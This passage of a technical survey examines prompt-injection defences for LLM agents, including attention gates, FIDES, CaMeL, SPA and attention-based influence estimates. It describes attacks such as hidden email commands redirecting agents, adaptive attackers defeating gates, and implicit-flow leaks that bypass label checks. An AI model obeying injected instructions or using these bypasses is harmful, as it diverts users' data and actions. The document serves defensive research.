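B is a table of 16 numbers shared by all layers and heads. Before the training on attacks, its entries are zero except for two large negative ones, which reduce attention from the user's tokens and the model's own tokens to external text. Training then adjusts B, α, the source embeddings and the model's original weights, leaving only the labels fixed. The training data include about 24,000 examples with an injected command.

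On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, at most 0.03% succeeded against Llama-3-8B, compared with up to 8.6% after the same training without the added components. In a test of general usefulness, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, so the two were about equal. For Mistral 7B, the judge preferred the new model's answers 42.7% of the time.

But the training examples apply the "external" label only to the injected command, and label the document around it as permitted text. Developers don't know in advance which sentence will be the attack, so a real application would have to label the whole page as external. The paper acknowledges that the model then suppresses the legitimate content too. The usefulness test used only ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether the model can still summarise an external page.

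The paper also tested two attacks that use the model's weights to search for a single string that works on many prompts, which is harder than tailoring a string to each prompt. The attacks succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time against the protected model, compared with 51% and 48% against the unprotected one, though the paper's text gives the second result as 0.9% rather than 1.6%.

### A finite penalty and a hard mask

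The attention bias in *Origin Is All You Need* imposes a finite penalty, so an attacker can recover the lost attention. The bias therefore doesn't provide the "physical-level separation" or the architectural guarantee that the paper claims. It would if the two negative entries in B were minus infinity, because it would then be a hard mask.

Suppose a position reads one trusted and one untrusted token. Let b be the penalty and a the amount by which the untrusted token's usual score exceeds the trusted one's. The untrusted token's share of the attention is

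exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b)).

| Lead of the untrusted token's score (a) | Share with no penalty | Share with a penalty of 5 | Share with a hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0% |

The attacker can't change the label, and so can't change b, but can change a by choosing the words. The attacker can also gain attention by writing more text. If the attacker writes 148 tokens that each score the same as the single trusted token before the penalty of 5, together they get about half the attention after it is applied.

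Scores are bounded because models normalise the activations they come from. A large enough penalty would therefore outweigh any score the model can produce, and rounding would reduce the remaining share to zero. But a penalty that large would block the page's facts along with its commands, as the span veto does. With a smaller one, protection depends on what the model has learned, and the low measured attack rates don't guarantee that it will hold. *Origin Is All You Need* doesn't report the size of its penalty.

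### Learned gates for each attention head

The method in *Heads of Security* leaves the model's original weights alone and gives each attention head its own penalties:

attention score = usual score + log σ(g)

Here σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which depends on the head and on the labels of the reading token and the token it reads. Adding log σ(g) to a score multiplies exp(score) by σ(g), so a gate of 0.1 lowers the score by 2.3. For GPT-OSS-20B, the method trains 18,432 parameters in total. Training on pairs of answers teaches the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injected command.

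Giving each head its own gate helps because heads do different jobs. After training, most heads shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted towards it. Shilov and colleagues compared separate gates with a single gate for all heads on AgentDojo tasks with attacks. With the single gate, the model completed 50.8% of the user's tasks and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. With separate gates, it completed 59.6% and 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

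A gate never reaches zero, so the penalty is always finite. Shilov and colleagues don't claim that the gates make a model secure. They tested the gates against much stronger attackers than the other two papers used. One attacker was a language model that learned from whether its injections worked. Another had the model's weights and used a search method that an AI system had refined over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. The table gives success rates on 100 attack goals from the benchmark InjecAgent. SecAlign is a defence that fine-tunes the model on similar data.

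| Attack on GPT-OSS-20B | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best attacker trained by trial and error | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Search using the weights, full budget | 95% | 100% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the undefended model resisted every fixed attack but failed almost every time against an attacker that could learn, which shows how little fixed attacks can reveal. The gates greatly reduced this attacker's success rate, although it rose to 36% in tests where the model did less reasoning. The gates only slowed the attacker that had the weights, which needed about three times as much computation to break half the cases.

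Other tests of adaptive attacks had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed benchmarks overestimate how robust defences are. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an ordinary program that checked the outputs let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Two attacks with access to the model's internals still succeeded 5.8% and 10.6% of the time against *SecPO* (2026), a defence based purely on training.

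The gates slightly reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-OSS-20B solved without attacks, from 66% to 63%. On AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the rate fell from 58% to 42%. The model also became worse at detecting attacks. When instructed to flag injected commands in emails, it flagged 3%, down from 11%. With only the gates that favour untrusted text switched on, it flagged 28%.

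The method labels everything the model writes as trusted, even a summary of an untrusted email. Denning's join rule would label that summary untrusted. One email in the collection of test attacks asks the model to repeat, word for word, a sentence telling an assistant to send a message. If the model does, the command appears in its output with a trusted label, and the gates for untrusted text no longer apply to it. Almost no attacks from that collection succeeded against the gates, but the design does not prevent untrusted commands from becoming trusted in this way.

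### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never close such gaps completely. They look at a model's control decisions: whether it refuses, which tools it may use, how it routes a request, and what it writes to memory. Their requirement is that rewording an untrusted text must not change these decisions. If s is the trusted instructions, then

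control(s, u) = control(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same for the task.

For example, a request in plain English and the same request in an encoded form should lead to the same decision. The argument has three steps:

1. If trusted and untrusted text share one set of embeddings, the model can't always tell them apart. Let V measure how far their representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Even the best possible guess about the source of a representation is then wrong with probability ½(1 − V), assuming both sources are equally common. With V at 0.8, that is 10%.
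2. A model that uses untrusted text has to give it some attention. The text therefore enters the activations from which the model computes its control decisions.
3. There are endlessly many ways to write the same message, and training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues assume that the model has no built-in, unforgeable separation of sources, that it makes control decisions from the same activations it uses for everything else, and that its representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap internally as well as at the input. They exempt models that use hard masks or separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and systems in which an outside program decides what the model may do.

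The third step is right that training examples can't certify a model. But this doesn't imply that the requirement fails on some untested input, which is the conclusion drawn in the proof of the main theorem. A model may behave correctly on every untested input, and its structure may even allow someone to prove it.

The requirement is also poorly suited to preventing prompt injection. A model that obeys every injected command, however the attacker words it, fully satisfies the requirement. A model can also violate it without any attack succeeding, for example by refusing a harmless request only when the request is written in code.

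Untrusted text can change a model's internal state without changing a decision based on that state. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first determines whether the model may send an email, and the second carries facts for a summary. The user's request contributes (1, 0). The software forces the first number to zero for every untrusted token, so a web page contributes (0, 7). If the request and the page get equal attention, the state is (0.5, 3.5). If the page gets 99% of the attention, the state is (0.01, 6.93). A rule that allows sending whenever the first number is above zero gives the same decision in both cases, and would do so for any page. However, every later layer would also have to keep the second number from affecting the first, which no ordinary language model does.

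Pant and colleagues' experiment fits this distinction. They gave two models a request with five kinds of injection added. Both models refused the harmful part every time, but the length and wording of their answers changed.

The argument therefore still allows content to be separated from control. It rules out full noninterference for any state that uses the untrusted text, but that follows from the definition. A guarantee for control has to come from how the system is built, for example by having one model plan without seeing untrusted text while another reads it without access to tools.

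Pant and colleagues list ASIDE among the designs their theorem doesn't cover, because attackers can't forge its labels. The first step of their argument does fail for ASIDE, since the labels always let the model tell data from instructions at its input. But the model still attends to untrusted text and its training set is still finite, so the other two steps apply. They also apply to the attention bias with a finite penalty and to the learned gates. Pant and colleagues point out, citing Sabelfeld and Myers, that labelling data as untrusted is not enough without enforcement.

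Even a perfect separation would not suit every task. A user may tell an assistant to delete a calendar entry if an email says the meeting is off. The email has to affect the action, because the user has endorsed its answer to that one question. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email that falsely says the meeting is off, even if it contains no command.

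## Tracking labels around a language model agent

Training can't guarantee that a model ignores the commands it reads, but a model can't act on a command by itself. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request to call a tool, and an ordinary program determines whether to run it. This program can label everything the model reads and refuse any call whose labels break a rule. It doesn't have to inspect the model's computation, because Denning's rule gives each output the join of all the input labels.

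Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft.

### One request through two planners

An agent keeps a history of the user's request, the model's tool calls and the tools' results, and its planner uses this history to choose the next step. FIDES attaches two labels to each message, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it, and gives the whole history the join of its messages' labels.

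Before each tool call, the program checks a policy. There are two basic policies:

- The trusted-action policy requires that only trusted data influenced the choice of the call and its arguments.
- The permitted-flow policy requires that everyone who would receive the data may already read it.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise her newest email and send the summary to Bob with prices.pdf attached. The email comes from a stranger and contains a hidden command to send the file to the stranger instead. The basic planner adds every tool result to the history, while FIDES keeps untrusted results out of it.

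| Step | Basic planner with label checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes the request | History is trusted | History is trusted |
| A tool reads the email | Email enters the history, which becomes untrusted | Email goes into a variable, and the history stays trusted |
| A model writes the summary | The planner's own model writes it, and the history stays untrusted | A separate model writes it into a second variable, and the history stays trusted |
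| The planner asks to send the summary and file to Bob | Program refuses | Program allows it |

With the basic planner, the program would block both the hidden command and what Alice asked for, because the model requested both calls after reading the email.

FIDES hides a result in a variable whenever the result's label is more restrictive than the history's. The planner receives only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`, and can pass this name to a tool. Just before the call, the program fills in the value, which keeps its own label. The choice to send and the recipient are therefore trusted, but the summary is not, so Alice's request succeeds if the policy accepts untrusted message text.

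In the two-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the model that reads untrusted text, such as an email, has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted text. The privileged model can use the quarantined model's results without seeing them. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) proved in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that, in a similar design, untrusted text can't change which steps the agent takes.

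The stranger's email can still change the data in those steps, for example by making the quarantined model write a false or empty summary. If Alice asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain an instruction to copy a password reset code from another, and the code then goes to Bob. The permitted-flow policy would stop this, because Bob is not allowed to read the email with the code. But some policies skip that check when the decision to send is trusted, so that users can share confidential files on purpose. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification. The comparison holds only if the contents are trusted as well as the decision, and the policies in their tests did not check tool arguments.

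### Constrained answers and their capacity

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of an email. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. If the planner reads the emails, its history becomes untrusted, so it can't create the event.

FIDES can instead query the quarantined model about whether there is a request and force the answer to be true or false. The planner reads this answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The planner's choice now depends on untrusted text, so the operator has to endorse the answer. The justification is that the answer can carry very little information. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is one bit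 for true or false and about 1.6 bits for a choice of three tasks.

The same limit applies to declassification, when the answer reveals something about a confidential document. But the bits add up across answers, so twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. If a confidential salary is a whole number below a million, twenty questions that each halve the remaining range are enough to find it exactly. Likewise, an attacker who controls twenty answers can choose among about a million courses of action if the planner responds differently to each combination.

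FIDES adds an answer's type to its label, but the label doesn't show how many answers were combined. Joining two true/false labels gives another true/false label, so a policy that accepts one such answer may accept twenty. An operator who wants to limit the total information has to add up the bits across answers, much as one tracks the total ε in differential privacy.

Even one bit can cause harm if it decides whether a payment goes out. In the calendar example, the capacity limit also doesn't cover the event's details. They reach the tool through a variable, so an attacker can choose the time and participants.

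### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both planning and reading. They left out the constrained answers, which few of the tasks needed. The table gives the share of tasks completed in runs without attacks.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
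| Basic, with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still read a variable and follow instructions in it. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either planner, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed.

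This result depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an operator can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the planner but showed their amounts, which counted as trusted. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. Whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker might be able to trigger a password change by making a large payment.

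The basic planner's losses are an example of label creep, because a single untrusted result restricts every later call. Confidentiality labels creep as well, since each document the agent reads can shrink the group of people who may see its answers. FIDES slows label creep by keeping results out of the history. Another approach keeps only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) used this approach to remove half of the label creep on AgentDojo.

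FIDES failed some tasks because GPT-4o confused variable names or called tools it didn't need. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of the two-model pattern, which has no solution for tasks in which untrusted data specifies the actions to take.

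### Asking the user less often

When a call fails the check, the agent can ask the user to approve the call instead of giving up. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs. Many commercial agents ask for approval before every action with serious effects, and labels can show which of these requests are unnecessary.

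The Prudentia system builds on FIDES. It tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can look for steps that comply. It also requires the planner to justify opening a variable. The table gives results for the model o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every action with serious effects | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
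| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks when it could request approval without limit, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. Prudentia needed about 19 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 37. On WASP, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read untrusted text.

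Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an attacker's item among the ten gets through if the user doesn't read the list carefully. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their evaluation that users approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, though they acknowledge that frequent questions teach people to click without reading.

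Approvals also have to be specific. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that drafts a reply and asks Alice to approve it. If her approval permits the next email of any kind, an injected command can use it first to send her private data. If the approval covers only the exact text of her reply, the injected email goes out only if the private data equals that text. In that case the reply leaves one step early, so an attacker who can time it still learns that the private data matches the reply.

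### Writing the whole program first

FIDES chooses its tool calls one at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a program, which in outline is

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
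email    = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: ...", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls the quarantined model. A command hidden in the messages can't add a step to the program, but it can change the address in `email` to the attacker's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy for each tool checks these records before every call. CaMeLoT can check some rules before the program starts. If a rule requires trusted recipients, CaMeLoT rejects this program because the address comes from the quarantined model.

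A fixed program stops many attacks without any labels. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task doesn't involve, so an attacker who can't change the program normally fails.

One exception arose when a task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that matched each kind of instruction to a tool. Although the program was fixed in advance, an attacker who controlled the file could make it call those tools. Two such attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies turned off, and none succeeded with them on.

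*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a stricter design, in which a plan can contain only six simple kinds of step and the program checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner gets only one attempt per request. On AgentDojo, adding label checks reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Most refusals happened because the plan passed untrusted results to a tool that required trusted ones.

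SPA also keeps labels on data it stores between requests. Suppose Alice asks for an invoice on Monday, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. On Tuesday, she tells the agent to pay the invoice. The account number still has its untrusted label, so SPA blocks the payment. For later requests, the planner receives only a description of each stored item, so a command hidden in the invoice can't reach the planner on Tuesday either.

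### The program-counter label

The conditions in an agent's program can create implicit flows. For example,

`if balance > 10000: send_email(stranger, "rich")`

sends a fixed text, but the stranger learns something about the balance from receiving it. To catch this, CaMeL keeps a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of all the conditions that led to the current step. Here the condition is secret, so the program-counter label is secret too, and CaMeL refuses the call.

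Garby and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because CaMeL raises labels only on the branch that runs. A version of Fenton's program can therefore copy the result of `balance > 10000` into a variable that keeps its public label. If a later condition tests this variable instead of the balance, CaMeL lets the email go out.

CaMeL's second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that requests a new program and tries again when a run fails. Whether a policy stops a run can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit of it. CaMeL doesn't track labels through this loop, so repeated retries can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

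SPA's design avoids both problems. It checks both branches of every condition under the condition's label, as a compiler can. The verdict depends only on the labels, so a refusal reveals nothing about a secret value, and there is no retry.

FIDES does not fully track this kind of influence for secrets. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let g stand for the combined effect that the steps of one run have on the tools' data. For any two data sets d and d′ that differ only in secrets, explicit secrecy requires

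public part of g(d) = public part of g(d′).

This compares the same steps on different secrets, whereas noninterference also accounts for whether a different secret would have led to different steps. Suppose an agent has stored 16 public web pages in variables. It then opens a confidential document and uses the contents to choose which page to send to a stranger. The permitted-flow check passes because the page is public, but the choice of page can reveal four bits about the document per call.

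Checking the label on the choice as well would prevent this leak. But the agent could then send nothing to outsiders after opening a confidential document, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They point out that explicit secrecy is the usual compromise in practical taint tracking. Explicit secrecy still stops an injected command from copying the document directly into a message.

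### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to cover these flows for agents of any structure. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can start a separate conversation or clear one, so developers can build the two-model pattern themselves instead of relying on a fixed design. If a model writes code, the code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it as its program-counter label. The interpreter stops any step that would change a public conversation while the program-counter label is secret. This closes the gap in Fenton's program, because whether public data changes can no longer depend on a secret.

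They proved in the proof assistant Lean that every program in the language satisfies probabilistic noninterference, except for what an observer can learn from whether it finishes. Suppose two starting points look the same to an observer. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that they lead to the visible result q. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never end or stop at a failed check. The theorem amounts to

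Σ_q max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1.

For example, one secret might give "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with 0.3, while another gives 0.6 and 0.3. The larger probabilities for each answer add up to 0.9, so the theorem allows this difference. It rules out 0.9 and 0.1 for one secret and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, because the larger probabilities add up to 1.8. If both programs always finish, the two distributions must be equal. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average probability of not finishing. The allowed difference is small for a single run, but anyone who can freely restart an agent from outside the language may be able to repeat the leak, as with CaMeL's loop.

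The language also has an explicit command for endorsing untrusted data. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can be the subject of a reply. With n categories, the attacker controls at most log₂(n) bits. According to a second theorem, endorsing untrusted data can't release secrets. Code reviewers can also find each endorsement in the program text, unlike flows through a deliberate gap in the tracking, which aren't marked there.

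Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the language. A failed attempt that tainted later ones would block them, so Randori develops a working program on artificial data before running it on the real data. They tested it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on and 32 with them off.

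Part of this advantage comes from looser rules, since Randori's planner may decide in advance to endorse certain untrusted data, and the agent implements only some of CaMeL's policies. With a different model, MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of 48 runs with endorsement and 26 without, while CaMeL with policies completed 18.

### What each system has to trust

All these systems rely on correct labels and policies. If someone marks a public web page as trusted, a command on it passes every check. The systems also trust the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as a gap, along with manipulated outputs and side channels. Users often paste text from elsewhere into a request, and a command in that text reaches the planner directly.

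FIDES also trusts its tool descriptions, which the planner reads. SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the planner. The planner first invents the tools it needs from the request alone, and a later step matches them to real tools. This matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the completion rate without label checks fell from 53% to 14%.

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA also treat the planner's model as trusted, which in effect endorses its weights. Garby and colleagues require less trust in the model. If a program contains no endorsements, their theorem holds even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it, because every sensitive tool still checks the labels of its inputs. But a planner that may endorse data can get any data past the integrity checks, so Randori's planner has to be trustworthy too.

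### Harm within permitted flows

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in the same case. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Switching endorsement off blocked the attack but also made the real task impossible. Labels can't distinguish the genuine file from the false one because both come from the same source and go to the same tool.

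Such an attack, like the false email about a cancelled meeting, needs no command. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it malicious data injection. Their examples are a false value in a payment and a harmful software package.

Dongol suggests comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. This separates what an injection adds from what the task allows anyway. An agent is relatively secure if the attacker can't use an injection to learn anything that the reference agent wouldn't reveal for some input. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected "send your calendar" reveals nothing that a genuine meeting request wouldn't, but an injected "also include the reset code" reveals something new, because the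 reference agent never sends that code.

Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted data, it has permanently given up every tool an injection could call. The agent then can't use those tools even to answer the email it has just read. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of the agent's steps. An agent that refuses every tool call also meets the standard, so task completion needs a separate test. The standard also allows any disclosure the task makes by design, so a stranger can still get Alice's calendar by asking for a meeting.

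## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Denning's join rule gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the prompt, including documents that did not affect the answer. *Sightline* examined language model calls in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. A system that could identify the inputs that affected the output could drop the labels of the rest.

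### Regenerating the answer from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks how to install a program. The model receives instructions from a trusted source and from an untrusted website. The join rule makes its answer untrusted, although the trusted source alone would have led to the same answer. Their method works as follows:

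1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. For each less restrictive label, the system keeps every document at or below that label and measures how well the model predicts the original answer from those documents alone.
3. A label is acceptable if perplexity rises by no more than a fixed tolerance, λ. The system picks one of the least restrictive acceptable labels.
4. The model writes a new answer from the documents at or below the chosen label, and the system returns only this answer, with that label.

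The last step provides the protection, because the model writes the new answer from a prompt that no longer contains the discarded documents. The selection is a guess, and a prompt injection may make it wrong. A wrong guess can make the answer worse, but the answer still can't draw on the discarded documents.

On three data sets, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases. In over 85% of cases in a test with agent conversations, it chose a better label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label. With only two labels, the method needs one check and one new answer. With many labels that can't be ranked against each other, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of documents. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use such a method but left it out for simplicity.

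### Secure multi-execution

An older technique from programming-language security, secure multi-execution, also withholds documents but doesn't estimate influence. It runs a program once for each security level. Each run receives only the inputs that its level may see, with default values in place of the rest, and only that run may produce output for that level. For a language model, this means

answer for level L = model(prompt, documents at or below L).

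If a secret document changes, the public run still receives the same input, so the public answer has the same distribution. This is noninterference by construction, and it holds for any model. If the secrets never affected the public output, the technique leaves that output unchanged.

The model must run once per security level. An agent also needs a rule for which run may call each tool, or it may send the same email twice. The system should start the public run without waiting for the secret one, because the secret run's duration may depend on secrets.

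Both methods produce an answer from permitted documents only. Secure multi-execution selects these documents according to the reader's clearance. In the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the selection also depends on the original answer, which the model generated with access to every secret.

### A leak through the selection

Suppose a company gives its model public profiles of the Paris and Rome offices and a secret memo naming the office suspected of fraud. A manager who isn't allowed to read the memo asks which office the next audit should cover. With the memo, the model names the suspected office with 99% probability. With only the two profiles, it answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Rome" 10%. Given only one profile, it names that office.

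A naive selector might keep only the documents that best support the original answer. If the memo names Rome, the selector keeps the Rome profile and drops the memo and the Paris profile. The model then writes "Rome" from public text alone, and the manager learns which city the memo named.

Siddiqui and colleagues' method prevents this leak because it keeps every document at or below the chosen label. If both profiles are public, it keeps both or neither. But the memo still affects whether the method lowers the label. The perplexity of a one-word answer is 1 divided by its probability. If the original answer was "Paris", removing the memo raises perplexity from 1.01 to 1.11, and with λ at 0.5 the system releases a new answer. If it was "Rome", perplexity rises from 1.01 to 10, so the answer stays secret, and a manager who gets no answer can infer that the memo names Rome.

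The original leak returns if the profiles have different labels that can't be ranked, such as {France} and {Italy}, and the manager is cleared for both. The system can then choose the label {France} when the original answer was "Paris" and {Italy} when it was "Rome".

| Method | Memo names Paris | Memo names Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Naive selector | Answer from the Paris profile | Answer from the Rome profile |
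| Siddiqui and colleagues, both profiles public | Answer from both profiles | No answer |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, profiles labelled {France} and {Italy} | Answer from the Paris profile | Answer from the Rome profile |
| Secure multi-execution | Answer from both profiles | Answer from both profiles |

Siddiqui and colleagues state that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label. This is true once the label is fixed, but the choice of label is an implicit flow, like a gate's choice of experts. As with FIDES's constrained answers, each choice reveals few bits, but the bits add up over repeated questions. The document search can also leak information, as in Engram, if secret documents push public ones out of the results.

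In SPA, Girrens and Wang label the choice itself with a program-counter label. Doing so here would put the memo's label back on the answer and cancel the benefit.

The leak is less serious for integrity if there are only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and the search can't push out trusted documents. An attacker who controls an untrusted document can then stop the system from releasing a trusted answer but can't affect its content, because the model always writes it from the same trusted documents.

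### Geometric Information Flow

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a system could record how much information an output carries about each input, instead of dropping labels completely. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, Geometric Information Flow. In the paper's example, an agent screens a job application whose CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys, and GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

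GIF asks what would happen if the embeddings of a passage changed slightly. It imagines adding random noise U, with variance τ in every direction, and then observing the next token Y. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about U on average. Computing this exactly would take too long for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

GIF score = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

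The I on the right is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's last activations respond to a small change in the passage, and W turns those activations into a score for each possible token. F describes how the token probabilities respond to the scores. If the embedding could move in only one direction, M would be a single number m, and the GIF score would be ½ log(1 + τm).

Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that the score is "locally sound", which means

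I(U; Y) ≤ GIF score + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ. The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to changes very close to the actual prompt. The result covers one prompt, one passage, one output token and noise that shrinks towards zero. It gives no bound for noise of any particular size, or for replacing one word with another, which moves the embedding by a jump.

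A small example from *Sightline* shows how an estimate can miss an input's influence. A model outputs either "approve" or "reject". The score for "approve" is 20u, where u depends on the passage, and the score for "reject" is always 0. In the recorded prompt, u is 1.

| Value of u | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| 1 (recorded prompt) | 0.999999998 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999998 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.000000002 |

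Small changes to the recorded prompt have almost no effect on the decision. M is about 0.0000008, and with τ at 0.01 the GIF score is about six billionths of a bit. But an attacker can flip the decision by writing a passage with u at −1. If the two passages are equally likely, the decision reveals almost one full bit about which one the model received. This does not violate local soundness, which does not cover a change this large.

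Štorek and colleagues nevertheless say that GIF can "certify zero flow". In their example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that mentions a neighbour's name but not the home address, and GIF gives the address a score of zero. This score shows at most that slight changes to the address would not have affected the comment, so a completely different address still might have.

The practical system departs further from the theorem. It estimates the scores from random samples, uses only their order, and passes the one to three highest-ranked passages to another language model, which allows or denies the action. A small open model can also compute the scores in place of a larger one. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters replaced one with 120 billion for this step, the F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 points. But the theorem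 then applies to the small model, not the one that took the action.

To test the ranking alone, Štorek and colleagues assumed the system knew which tokens were injected or private, and counted how many of them GIF ranked among the 50 most influential. They then compared agent runs that broke the rules with runs that did not. Averaged over six models, a run with a successful injection scored higher than a harmless run 91% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark and 92% on the MSB benchmark. For privacy leaks, the figure was 75% on the AgentDAM benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing.

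### Sightline's calibrated miss rate

*Sightline* uses attention instead. For each input, it records how much each head attends to that input while the model produces the output. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, then predicts from these numbers whether the output used the input.

The training is necessary because attention can overstate or understate a passage's influence. A head may attend strongly to a passage but pass on nothing from it, or give almost no attention to a passage that determines the output. In one constructed case, a passage gets two billionths of the attention, but changing it would raise that share to nearly 100% and flip the output. As in Fenton's program, the output carries information because something did not happen, in this case the head attending to the passage.

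*Sightline* proves that if no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to that input have no effect on the output. But in ordinary models, attention almost always forms such a chain, so this rule rarely justifies dropping a label.

The guarantee for inputs that truly affected an output is statistical. Suppose the researchers have 999 groups of related programs. They draw one such input from each group and sort the 999 inputs by Sightline's score. To miss at most 1% of these inputs, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and drop the label of any input that scores below it. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold.

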